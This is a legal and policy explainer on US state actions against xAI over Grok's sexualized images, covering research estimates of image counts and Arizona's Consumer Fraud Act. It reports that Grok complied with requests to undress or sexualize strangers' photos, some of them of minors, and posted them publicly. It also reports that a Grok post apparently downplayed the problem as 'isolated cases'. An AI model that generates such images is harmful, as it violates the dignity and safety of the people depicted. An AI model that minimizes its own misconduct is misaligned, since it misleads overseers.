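# How Arizona and other US states have acted against xAI over Grok's sexual images

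## The Grok images and the companies and officials involved

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023. It produces text, pictures and short videos in response to users' requests. It runs inside X, the social network that Musk bought as Twitter in late 2022, and has its own app and website. At the end of December 2025, X users began using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualized images. Researchers estimated that it made millions of these images in about eleven days. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened an investigation on January 15, 2026, and eight days later she and 34 other attorneys general sent xAI a letter of demands. Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

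Those cases turn partly on mundane facts about the product, such as who could see a picture and which of Musk's companies published it.

### Grok on X and outside it

The City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a complaint that accuses Musk's companies of deceiving consumers, describes two ways to get a picture from Grok on X. A user could write to the chatbot, either in a dedicated tab or by tagging @Grok in any post, and receive up to four images in about three to five seconds. A user could also press an "edit image" button on a new upload or a photo in an existing post. These are the city's allegations, though anyone with an account could have checked how the buttons worked.

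The scandal arose when users replied to photos that other people had posted on X and asked Grok to alter them. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same public thread. Nobody asked the person in the photo for permission, and that person might learn of the picture only by coming across it. According to the City of Baltimore, many AI tools show a picture only to the person who requested it, whereas Grok routinely put its images into X's public media feed by default.

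Users of Grok's separate app and website could upload pictures, alter them and animate them into clips of six to fifteen seconds with generated sound. Baltimore's lawyers, relying on an investigation by *WIRED*, allege that the results were far more explicit than those on X. Outsiders could see what Grok posted on X but mostly couldn't see what people made in the app, so the images they saw were probably milder than the rest.

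Nudification means using software to alter a photo of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. Websites dedicated to it existed well before Grok, but their users have to find the site, bring a photo from elsewhere, and then find a place to share the result. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience, which often included the victim's own followers, were already in one place. The same corporate group also ran both Grok, which made the pictures, and X, which spread them, whereas pictures from a nudification site usually spread on another company's platform.

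The audience was also much larger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, puts the combined monthly users of Grok and X at about 520 million at the end of December 2025. About 89 million of them used Grok's AI features, though most of that use presumably had nothing to do with pictures of people.

### From Grok Imagine to the January backlash

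xAI released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, on August 4, 2025. A user who wanted to animate a generated picture chose among four settings, one of which xAI called "spicy". An xAI employee had written on X that this mode "can do nudity", in a post that has since disappeared. SpaceX later chose softer words for investors: in a passage that appears in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, it groups spicy mode with features that give "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". On August 5 Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at *The Verge*, reported that the tool had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift although she had not asked for nudity. Two days later xAI made the generator free for everyone.

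On August 14, fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked for an investigation in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). They sent the letter to the state attorneys general, the United States Attorneys (federal prosecutors) and the Federal Trade Commission. The groups had tested the product three days earlier and found that it did not offer the spicy setting for photos of real people that users uploaded. But it did make nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, and those could closely resemble a real person.

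They called the restriction on uploads "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any time, and wrote that reversing it would release a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or videos of real people). They also objected to the age check, which asked phone users for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in and only required website users to click a button. Among other legal grounds, they cited laws against AI-generated intimate images, which they counted in 38 states, and state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

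The predicted flood did come, but through image editing on X rather than the spicy video setting. Image editing had shown problems even before the letter. Baltimore's lawyers cite a *Glamour* reporter whose photo Grok sexualized in June 2025 at another X user's request.

Accounts differ on when the abuse began to grow rapidly. The City of Baltimore alleges that it grew after the free release in August and then surged with Grok 4.1, a version with expanded image generation and editing that xAI released around November 17. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the company gave all users image generation and editing in December. Both accounts could be true if the capability came in November and general access a few weeks later, but a court may have to settle the dates.

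By the new year, large numbers of users were tagging Grok under strangers' photos. On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Baltimore's lawyers treat the post as advertising for the feature. Musk was free to joke about a picture of himself, so their argument depends on how his tens of millions of followers understood the post.

In the first two days of January, the Grok account on X appeared to admit that there had been "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing, and said that improvements were under way. Baltimore's lawyers attribute the post to the companies. The text they quote ends with a character count, "(214 chars)", which suggests that the chatbot wrote it and no employee edited it. It is unclear how much such a post can prove about what xAI's staff knew.

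On January 5, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to regulators again. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Ben Winters (2026), who directs the federation's work on AI and privacy, wrote that since August a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos had given way to a bot that altered them on command in a public feed. He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI, not AI "gone rogue".

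Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, however, quotes a company spokesperson who said in November that the people responsible had acted by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and had worked aggressively to get around the safeguards. That account is hard to reconcile with events in early January if, as Baltimore alleges, minimal prompting was enough. It may better describe misuse after xAI tightened its restrictions, which it began to do around January 8 by limiting image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers.

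Governments abroad moved faster than American ones. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation the following Monday (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

### What the law calls these images

A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual image of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. Examples include a private photo that a former partner leaks and a fake that software produces from a holiday snapshot. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a minor, regardless of consent. Many state laws now include AI-generated material in the definition of CSAM.

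Much of what Grok made may be neither NCII nor CSAM. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, lists "other non-consensual sexualized images" separately from both. A picture that puts a clothed woman into swimwear without her permission can be humiliating without showing nudity, so a statute that defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual acts might not cover it. Virginia and Oregon sued under state consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit deceptive or unfair business practices. This avoids some of that difficulty because the state has to show that the company misled or mistreated consumers, but does not have to prove that each picture was NCII.

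### xAI, X Corp., SpaceX and SpaceXSI

The lawsuits name several companies because Musk's businesses kept merging and changing names. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a company separate from X Corp., which operates X. xAI bought X on March 28, 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026, shortly after the scandal broke. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. Baltimore sued before the name change and Oregon after it, so their lawsuits use different names for the same businesses.

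| Role | Defendants in Baltimore's suit (March 2026) | Defendants in Oregon's suit (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Develops and runs Grok | x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC | SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC |
| Operates X | X Corp. | X Corp. |
| Parent company | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) |

In everyday usage, "xAI" is applied more loosely than this. The Oregon Department of Justice's press release for Oregon's suit, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026), uses the name for the AI and social media subsidiaries together. In SpaceX's share-offering document, "xAI" also includes xAI's subsidiaries.

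The distinctions between the companies matter in court. Baltimore's lawyers allege that the x.AI companies own and control Grok, while X Corp. hosts and distributes the pictures and supplies the infrastructure through which consumers reach the image tools. The case against SpaceX is harder to make. SpaceX did not own xAI in December and early January, and American law does not ordinarily hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's conduct merely because it owns the subsidiary. The city's complaint emphasizes that Musk ran or controlled all of the companies throughout. SpaceX describes the mergers as deals between "entities under common control", which helps the city a little, but that is an accounting classification and does not determine liability. The timing problem does not apply to conduct after February 2.

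### What a state attorney general can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Most states elect their attorney general, and candidates campaign on consumer protection. Jay Jones, who filed Virginia's suit, unseated the incumbent in November 2025 after campaigning against "digital exploitation," among other things, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers*.

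Attorneys general have several tools short of a lawsuit, which differ mainly in how much they require a company to do. A public letter requires nothing, but it puts pressure on the company through publicity and the possibility of further action. Attorneys general sent one to Meta in 2025 about investment-scam advertisements and one to xAI in January 2026. In *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, interprets the xAI letter's closing requests for information as part of a continuing dialogue.

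Opening an investigation does not by itself require the company to do anything. The attorney general's staff can collect public posts, interview victims and ask for voluntary answers. To compel answers, they can issue a civil investigative demand, a legally binding order to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit is filed. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company can ask the court to narrow it or throw it out. This is probably the most useful power for investigating a product like Grok, because the evidence about why xAI removed or never built a safeguard is in the company's own messages and test results. Offices often keep these demands confidential, so an investigation may be active even after a long period without public news.

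California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, 2026, and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026). A cease-and-desist letter is a formal demand to stop conduct that the sender calls illegal. It isn't binding until a court acts, but it puts the company on notice, which can count against it later if a statute punishes willful violations more heavily.

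Only a lawsuit can end in a court order against the company's will. A state can ask for civil penalties, which the company pays to the state, often per violation. It can also seek an injunction ordering the company to change its conduct, restitution to consumers, and disgorgement, which makes the company give up profits it made unlawfully. Many such cases settle, typically with a payment and promises about future conduct but no admission of wrongdoing. Otherwise, a judge dismisses the case or it goes on to judgment. An attorney general doesn't have to take these steps in order. The office can sue without first sending a letter, or close an investigation without telling anyone what it found.

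All of these are civil measures. The state generally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can win money or a court order. A criminal prosecution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and can end in prison. Local prosecutors bring most criminal cases under state law, and an attorney general's criminal powers vary by state. Prosecutions over AI-generated images have tended to target individuals. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International AI Regulation* (2026) cites the example of a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors charged in May 2024 with producing and distributing thousands of realistic images of minors.

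xAI would like the Grok affair to go the same way. In the statement that Rankin reports, the company called attempts to make this material a serious crime and said that the individuals involved should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law". The states can agree with that and still sue, since a user may commit a crime with a product whose maker misled the public about its safeguards.

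## How many sexualized images Grok made, and how they were counted

xAI says a limited number of users broke its rules, which is easier to believe if Grok made only a few sexualized images. Several researchers and news organizations tried to count the images in January 2026. None had access to xAI's records, so they relied mostly on what was public on X, and they counted different things on different days.

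### The estimate of 3 million

The best-known estimate is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X from December 29 through January 8. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, and the center applied that share to the total.

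An image counted as sexualized if it looked like a photograph and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. This broad definition covers both the images the center found of women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape and an image of someone in an ordinary bikini on a beach. The researchers did not have the prompts or the source photos, so they could not tell edited photos of real people from pictures that Grok made from text alone. They also did not assess consent. An unknown part of the 3 million therefore involved no victim.

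With a random sample this large, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way, but mistakes by the classifier matter more. The center gives its tool an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of sexualized images that the tool found. A high score means few errors of both kinds, but it doesn't show whether the tool flagged too many images or too few. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution because software had sorted the images.

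Two other analyses make the estimate more credible. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, started with a total of more than 4.4 million images for December 31 through January 8, supplied by Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of those images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. By their deliberately conservative estimate, at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized pictures of women.

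*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, used a third sample and a third classifier, Google's Gemini model. Gemini classified 53% of 20,000 images from December 25 through January 1 as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. Women made up 81% of that group, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, which is very close to the newspaper's figure.

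The agreement is useful because xAI has an obvious way to challenge the center's credibility. Musk sued the center in 2023 over how it collected data from X for research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### Why the hourly rates differ

Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, found a much lower rate. She examined the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on January 5–6 and counted about 6,700 an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The report does not explain how she collected or classified the images. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* mistakenly gives 6,700 as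 the total for the whole day.

Both rates can be sound, because the higher one is an average over a period when Grok's daily output varied greatly and need not match any particular day. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before December 31 and about fourteen times as many in the next nine.

The definitions differ too, but they probably explain little of the gap, because Oh calculated that a higher share of Grok's images were sexualized (85%) than the center did (65%). The gap seems to come mainly from the total number of images. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 images of every kind per hour, and the center's imply about 17,500. Either Grok posted far less than usual that day, or Oh's collection caught only part of what it posted, in which case 6,700 is a minimum. X's own daily totals would show which explanation is right.

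Oh also found that the other top five websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, which heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* interprets as their combined output. The comparison slightly overstates Grok's lead because her count for Grok included pictures that were merely suggestive, but Grok would still be far ahead even after a large correction.

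Copyleaks, a company that makes AI-detection software, estimated that Grok made about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator, compared with the center's average of 190 a minute. The Copyleaks estimate covered only images in the stream it had observed that it considered nonconsensual.

The news agency Reuters counted requests instead of pictures. Its article *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that users made 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis during a ten-minute period around midday Eastern time on January 2. Most targets were young women, but a few were men and one was a monkey. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more.

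Reuters' tally covered only ten minutes and one kind of request, which is too little to extrapolate from, and Reuters said it could not determine the full extent of the surge. Unlike the larger samples, though, the tally links what users asked for to what Grok did. Most of the 102 requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so any count made later can miss posts. Bouchaud collected a week of posts on January 2 and would have missed any that users or X had already deleted.

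### Images of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample. Software helped pick out candidates, and researchers then checked by eye that the person was "clearly under the age of 18". Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of 23,338 images. Chance affects this estimate more because it is based on so few images, and a reasonable range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

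The method seems more likely to undercount than overcount. A manual check removes false positives but can't catch children the software missed, and the word "clearly" leaves out older teenagers who could pass for adults. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count.

Those 23,000 images of children are about 0.8% of the 3 million sexualized images. Bouchaud's report gives a figure of 2%, but that is the share of all images, not just sexualized ones, that showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever that person was wearing.

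| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 – January 8 | December 25 – January 1 |
| Images in sample | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sexualized, or in minimal attire | 65% | 53% |
| Appeared 18 or younger, in any clothing | No figure | 2% (about 400 images) |
| Young and sexualized, or in minimal attire | 101 images (0.5%) | 30 images (0.15%) |

The last row is the closest to a fair comparison, and it reverses the order. Bouchaud went through the 2% by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. The lower number isn't surprising, because this category is narrower than the center's and most of the sample dates from before the surge. The age limit also differs slightly from the legal one, since it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Gemini estimated ages from the pictures, and its estimates are least reliable for people near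 the age limit.

Some of the children in Bouchaud's sample appeared to be under five. In most of the other examples, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok carried them out.

On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone.

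### The material on Grok's own site and app

None of these counts covers the output of Grok's website and app, which is mostly private. *WIRED* was able to see some of it through links that users had created with the "share" button on Grok's site. Google could index these links, which let anyone find the pages through a search. Users had apparently assumed that nobody else would see them.

heise online reports that *WIRED* found photorealistic sexual videos, some with blood added and some that appeared to show famous women. AI Forensics, which worked with *WIRED*, identified clips that seemed to show minors. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes AI Forensics' review of two thousand user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. The group called the material "vastly more explicit" than what Grok posted on X, and reported the suspected images of minors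 to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of CSAM.

Links that users chose to share and Google happened to index are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how much of this material existed or what share of Grok's private output was sexual. They can establish that Grok was able to make it, because a handful of authentic examples is enough to show that. They also show why counts from X alone could overstate the improvement. By January 13–14, after X had begun to restrict the tool, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics, but Grok's site and app were still producing explicit material.

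The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) describes images of girls aged between 11 and 13. Analysts at the foundation, a British child-safety organization, found the images after users of a dark-web forum boasted of making such pictures with Grok Imagine. The analysts judged the images criminal under British law, but said only that they appeared to come from Grok.

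### From an estimate to legal proof

Unlike the people who produced the large counts, the British analysts compared particular images with a legal definition. Bouchaud says explicitly that the work makes no legal assessment. The center's 3 million includes images of people in swimwear, so many may fall outside laws that require nudity, and a court calculating civil penalties could not count all 3 million as violations.

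The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* contrasts the center's findings on images of children with Musk's statement that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The two don't contradict each other, because the center counts a child in a bikini as sexualized, even though the child isn't naked. Whether such a picture is CSAM depends on the picture and on the wording of each state's law.

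Consent is hard to establish from public posts, even with better data. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied a later period and looked at the request and, where available, the source photo alongside the result. They still couldn't rule out that the person asking was the person in the picture, and their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate.

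The samples also don't record where the people in the pictures live. One woman who spoke to Reuters is a musician in Rio de Janeiro, and the reporters could not immediately identify most of the other people pictured. The millions of images very probably include someone from Arizona, but a claim that depends on harm to an Arizona resident needs a specific resident who was harmed. The state can look for one through complaints from the public, and X and xAI could search their account records.

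What xAI knew is the hardest thing to prove from outside the company. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon blame the spread of the images on choices made in building Grok. The huge volume of output is consistent with that argument, but also with a company that tested its product badly and reacted slowly. Published research can show that xAI had notice from the day the findings were published, but not what its staff expected when they released the editing tool. Workers' accounts come closer to showing what the company knew. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had encountered AI-generated CSAM, but an investigator would still want to know whom they told and what happened next.

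Only internal records could replace the estimates with a count. Logs of prompts, source photos and outputs, if xAI kept them, would cover Grok's website and app as well as X. Test results from before the release would show whether staff had seen Grok undress people in photos, and staff messages might show who approved the release. A full set of user complaints and replies could show how the company generally handled reports, which a single case does little to prove. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her to X and never received a response. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

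The records might also help xAI. The large samples contain only pictures that Grok made, so they can't be used to count the requests it refused. If the records showed that Grok's filters had blocked most attempts, or that engineers had worked on a fix from the first day, xAI's story about determined rule-breakers would be more credible.

At least some of this evidence should still exist. On January 8, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to AI Forensics. By then, the companies should also have a duty under American law to preserve anything relevant to the lawsuits in Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon.

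## Arizona's investigation and its Consumer Fraud Act

Kris Mayes has the power to demand such records from xAI without first filing a lawsuit. She has not said publicly whether she has used it.

### The January 15 announcement

On January 15, 2026, Mayes announced that her office was investigating reports that people had used Grok to make and distribute potentially illegal content, including sexual images of children. The investigation aimed "to determine whether Arizona law has been violated", according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*. She asked Arizonans who believed Grok had harmed them, including people who appeared in nonconsensual images, to file a complaint.

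Mayes referred only to "recent reporting", but her spokesman, Richie Taylor, linked to a *WIRED* article in an email quoted in The Center Square's *California, Arizona launch investigations into Grok*. The article was about violent sexual images of adults and sexualized videos of apparent minors, and Taylor wrote that "these reports and others" had led the office to focus on Grok. The description fits *WIRED*'s investigation of Grok's own website and app. If that is the article, Arizona's inquiry began at least partly with material that the public counts of images on X left out. xAI's media department replied to the news service's questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

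In the announcement, Mayes named no statute, set no deadline and did not say that she had demanded any documents. She called Grok "X's" chatbot and never mentioned xAI. None of this is unusual on the first day of an investigation, and keeping the question broad lets Arizona consider its criminal laws on intimate images and CSAM as well as its consumer-protection statute.

The Center Square directed readers to the office's page for criminal complaints, although the office has a separate form for consumer complaints. That may reflect how the office saw the case in January, or the reporter may have just picked that page.

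### What has happened since

Eight days later Mayes signed the joint letter to xAI. Little information is available about what Arizona did next. By early December 2026, no reports had emerged that the state had sued xAI, settled with it, or announced the end of its investigation. Rankin reported no Arizona case when Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23.

This silence is weak evidence that the investigation has stalled. Under FindLaw's *§ 44-1525. Confidentiality of information or evidence*, whatever people provide to the Arizona attorney general stays confidential unless she decides that publishing it would serve justice and the public interest. Even then, she may not publish the names of the interested parties. The rule concerns what her office receives. It doesn't clearly prevent her from announcing that she has sent a demand, but it doesn't require an announcement. Her staff could have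 anywhere from none to thousands of xAI's internal messages by now.

Other states may also be doing some of the investigative work. The California attorney general's office told The Center Square in January that it had been in touch with "sister states" about Grok.

Mayes, a Democrat, will still be in office to decide what happens next. She won re-election in November, according to Schutsky's *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race* (2026). Her opponent was Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the state Senate, according to the Arizona Republic's *Mayes has wide lead over Petersen in Arizona attorney general race* (2026). A successor could have dropped the inquiry without explanation. Her victory removes that possibility, but it does not show that she plans to sue.

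She sued OpenAI in October, so a general reluctance to sue AI companies doesn't explain the lack of a suit against xAI either. Her lawyers may still be collecting evidence about Grok, or they may have reviewed it and found the case harder than it seemed in January.

### What the Act prohibits

The Arizona Consumer Fraud Act dates from 1967. Mayes has not said she would use it against xAI, but it is the obvious candidate for a civil case. Its main prohibition, in the Arizona Legislature's *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*, covers deception, misrepresentation, false promises, "deceptive or unfair" acts and practices, and the concealment or omission of a material fact. The practice must occur "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise".

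For an omission, the state must also show that the company intended others to rely on it. The sentence does not require this for a misrepresentation or an unfair practice.

The Act also applies whether or not anyone "has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". That helps Arizona, because researchers could not tell where the people in Grok's pictures lived. Mayes could in principle sue over a misleading advertisement aimed at Arizonans without naming one who believed it. Victims would still be useful as witnesses, especially to show that a practice was unfair, which is presumably one reason she asked for complaints.

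Arizona courts interpret "deceptive" broadly. They ask whether a statement tends to mislead even the least sophisticated reader, so technical accuracy is not always a defense.

### Which of xAI's statements could be deceptive

The state's best evidence of deception is probably in xAI's own rules. The company has said that people who made the images were violating its terms of service. Customers who learn that a service bans sexual images of real people may well assume that it tries to block them. If xAI's staff knew that Grok was producing such images on request, the state could argue that the ban gave a false impression. xAI would answer that a rule for users is not a promise about how well the software will stop them from breaking it. Much would then depend on what else xAI told customers about its filters and enforcement.

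Some later statements are easier to test. Rankin reports that the company said in November it had acted promptly to tighten protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it responds to attempts to break its safeguards with "appropriate measures, including actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement." Internal records could show how quickly staff acted, how many accounts they suspended and how many cases they sent to the police. But the company was responding to lawsuits, ten months after the worst of the abuse, and could say that it was not trying to sell anything. It could say the same about Musk's January statement that he was "not aware" of naked underage images. Because that statement is about his own knowledge, the state would also have to prove what he had seen or heard.

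The Grok account's early reference to "isolated cases" was about images of minors, which were a small part of the total, so estimates of thousands of sexualized images an hour do not by themselves show that it was false. Grok probably generated the post itself, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's statement counts as a representation by the company.

Spicy mode is a poor fit for a deception claim because xAI was fairly open that it offered sexual content, and it supplied what it offered. Advertising a harmful feature may be objectionable, but an accurate advertisement does not mislead the buyer.

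An argument about omission would focus on people who posted ordinary photos on X. The state could say that the companies should have warned them that any stranger could have Grok undress them in the replies, which almost anyone would want to know before posting a picture. But X displayed the "edit image" button openly, so the companies could deny concealing anything. The state would also need evidence that the companies intended users to rely on their silence, not just that they were careless.

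### Why unfairness may fit better

Mayes would avoid most of these difficulties if she argued that releasing the editing tool without adequate safeguards was unfair, because she wouldn't have to prove a false statement. That argument also fits what she said in January, when she accused technology companies of building powerful tools and then choosing to "look the other way", but did not accuse anyone of lying to customers.

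The Act does not define "unfair", but it allows courts to use federal interpretations of the Federal Trade Commission Act as a guide. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Grok's image editing comes close to meeting each point. A sexualized picture in a public thread can seriously harm the person in it. She could hardly have avoided it except by keeping her photos off X, and even then someone could have uploaded one to Grok's app. The tool also had harmless uses, but xAI could apparently have kept many of them while blocking the worst requests. The share of revealing images on X fell sharply once the company began restricting the tool in January. xAI could reply that a crude filter also blocks swimwear advertisements and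 medical pictures, and that engineers needed to see real-world misuse to learn what to block.

The word "consumers" in the federal test is a bigger obstacle. A woman who has never used X or Grok is not a customer of either in the ordinary sense, and Arizona courts have described the Act as a law about dealings between merchants and consumers. The state could focus on victims who had X accounts. There must be many, because users so often took the photos from victims' own posts. The state could also point out that the federal test is only a guide.

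### Whether a free chatbot involves a sale

Each of these theories also requires a connection with a "sale or advertisement". Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1521. Definitions*, "merchandise" includes services and intangibles, so a chatbot easily qualifies. A "sale" includes an offer or attempt to sell merchandise "for any consideration". Consideration is what each side gives the other in a bargain, and it need not be money.

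For people who used Grok without paying, the state would have to identify something else they gave in exchange. They accepted terms of service and supplied prompts and pictures, which have some value to an AI company. X users also see advertisements, which earn X much of its money. xAI would argue that hardly anyone calls opening a free account a purchase, and that if attention and data always count as payment, almost everything online is a "sale". Under the definition, a judge could reasonably rule either way.

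The state may not need to win that argument, because an advertisement is enough. The Act defines "advertisement" to include an attempt to induce someone, "directly or indirectly", to take on an obligation or acquire an interest in merchandise. A person who joins a free service arguably takes on an obligation by accepting its terms. The state could also argue that companies give away a basic version partly to attract paying customers, so xAI was indirectly advertising its subscriptions when it made Grok's image generator free in August 2025.

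The question is much easier to answer for paid subscriptions. A customer who pays for Grok has bought a service, and the Act ordinarily covers misleading claims about such a service. In January, xAI limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature, but it also made the feature something xAI sold, which complicates the company's position. If subscribers kept using it to make nonconsensual images, the state could tie those images to a sale more directly than the ones from New Year's week.

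For the earlier images, Mayes's office could separate paying customers' requests from everyone else's, if the companies' account records allow it. Considering only the paying customers' requests might leave out a large part of the surge.

Even with a subscription, the buyer and the victim are usually different people. A man who pays for Grok and uses it to digitally undress a classmate may have received exactly what he expected. The Act requires an unfair practice to be connected with a sale, but does not expressly require the buyer to be the person harmed. Mayes would rely on that wording. xAI would argue that a consumer-fraud law protects people from bad bargains, and that other laws should cover injuries to people outside the sale.

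Under the Act, a "person" can be a corporation, but also an officer, a director or a stockholder. Mayes could therefore try to include Musk as a defendant, or SpaceX as the owner of the other companies. She would still need to show that each had engaged in the unlawful practice.

### The power to demand evidence

Mayes's staff can compel answers only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has violated the Act, is violating it or is about to, under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1524. Powers of attorney general*. This standard is much lower than the one for winning a lawsuit. The published research on Grok would probably help a great deal in meeting it, but the office would also have to connect the images with a deceptive or unfair business practice.

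| Power | What it might produce in an investigation of Grok |
|---|---|
| Require a written statement under oath about a product's sale and advertising | When each group of users received image editing, and how many Arizonans paid for it |
| Question people under oath | Accounts from those who approved the release, or from workers who came across CSAM |
| Inspect and copy records | Safety tests, prompt logs, user complaints and staff messages |
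| Examine the merchandise itself | Access to the version of Grok that was running in December 2025, if xAI kept it |
| Impound records, with a court order | Secure custody of the logs until the case is over |

The Arizona Legislature's *44-1526. Subpoena; hearing; rules and regulations* also lets the attorney general subpoena "any person" and hold hearings. Neither xAI nor X Corp. has its headquarters in Arizona, but her office may serve a subpoena outside the state, in some cases by registered mail. Enforcing a subpoena against a former engineer in California could be harder than serving it, and might require a California court's help.

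If xAI refused to comply, Mayes could ask the state's superior court for a hearing, where a judge would decide whether Mayes had reasonable cause. If so, the judge must grant "appropriate relief" under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1527. Failure to supply information or obey subpoena; hearing*. This can include holding the company in contempt and stopping it from selling or advertising the product under investigation until it complies. A sales ban could temporarily halt new Grok subscriptions in Arizona. A judge might hesitate to go that far over a dispute about documents, but the possibility gives xAI a reason to negotiate.

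Mayes could ask the judge to look at her evidence privately if showing it to xAI would damage the investigation. Several of these powers refer to the sale or advertisement of merchandise, so if xAI contested a demand, a court might have to consider long before any trial whether free use of Grok counts as either.

### What a court could order

After an investigation, the attorney general can sue for an injunction. The Arizona Legislature's *44-1528. Remedies; injunction; other reliefs; receiver* allows a court to issue any orders needed to prevent further unlawful practices. In a Grok case, Mayes might ask for a working block on sexual edits of real people's photos, tests before each new release, or accurate descriptions of the safeguards. A finding of deception would readily support an order about advertising, but an order to redesign the product would be easier to justify if the court had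 found the design itself unfair.

The court can also order a company to return money it obtained through an unlawful practice. If xAI misled subscribers, they might get refunds. Most of the people in the pictures paid xAI nothing for Grok, so they would get nothing from this remedy and would have to seek compensation under a different law.

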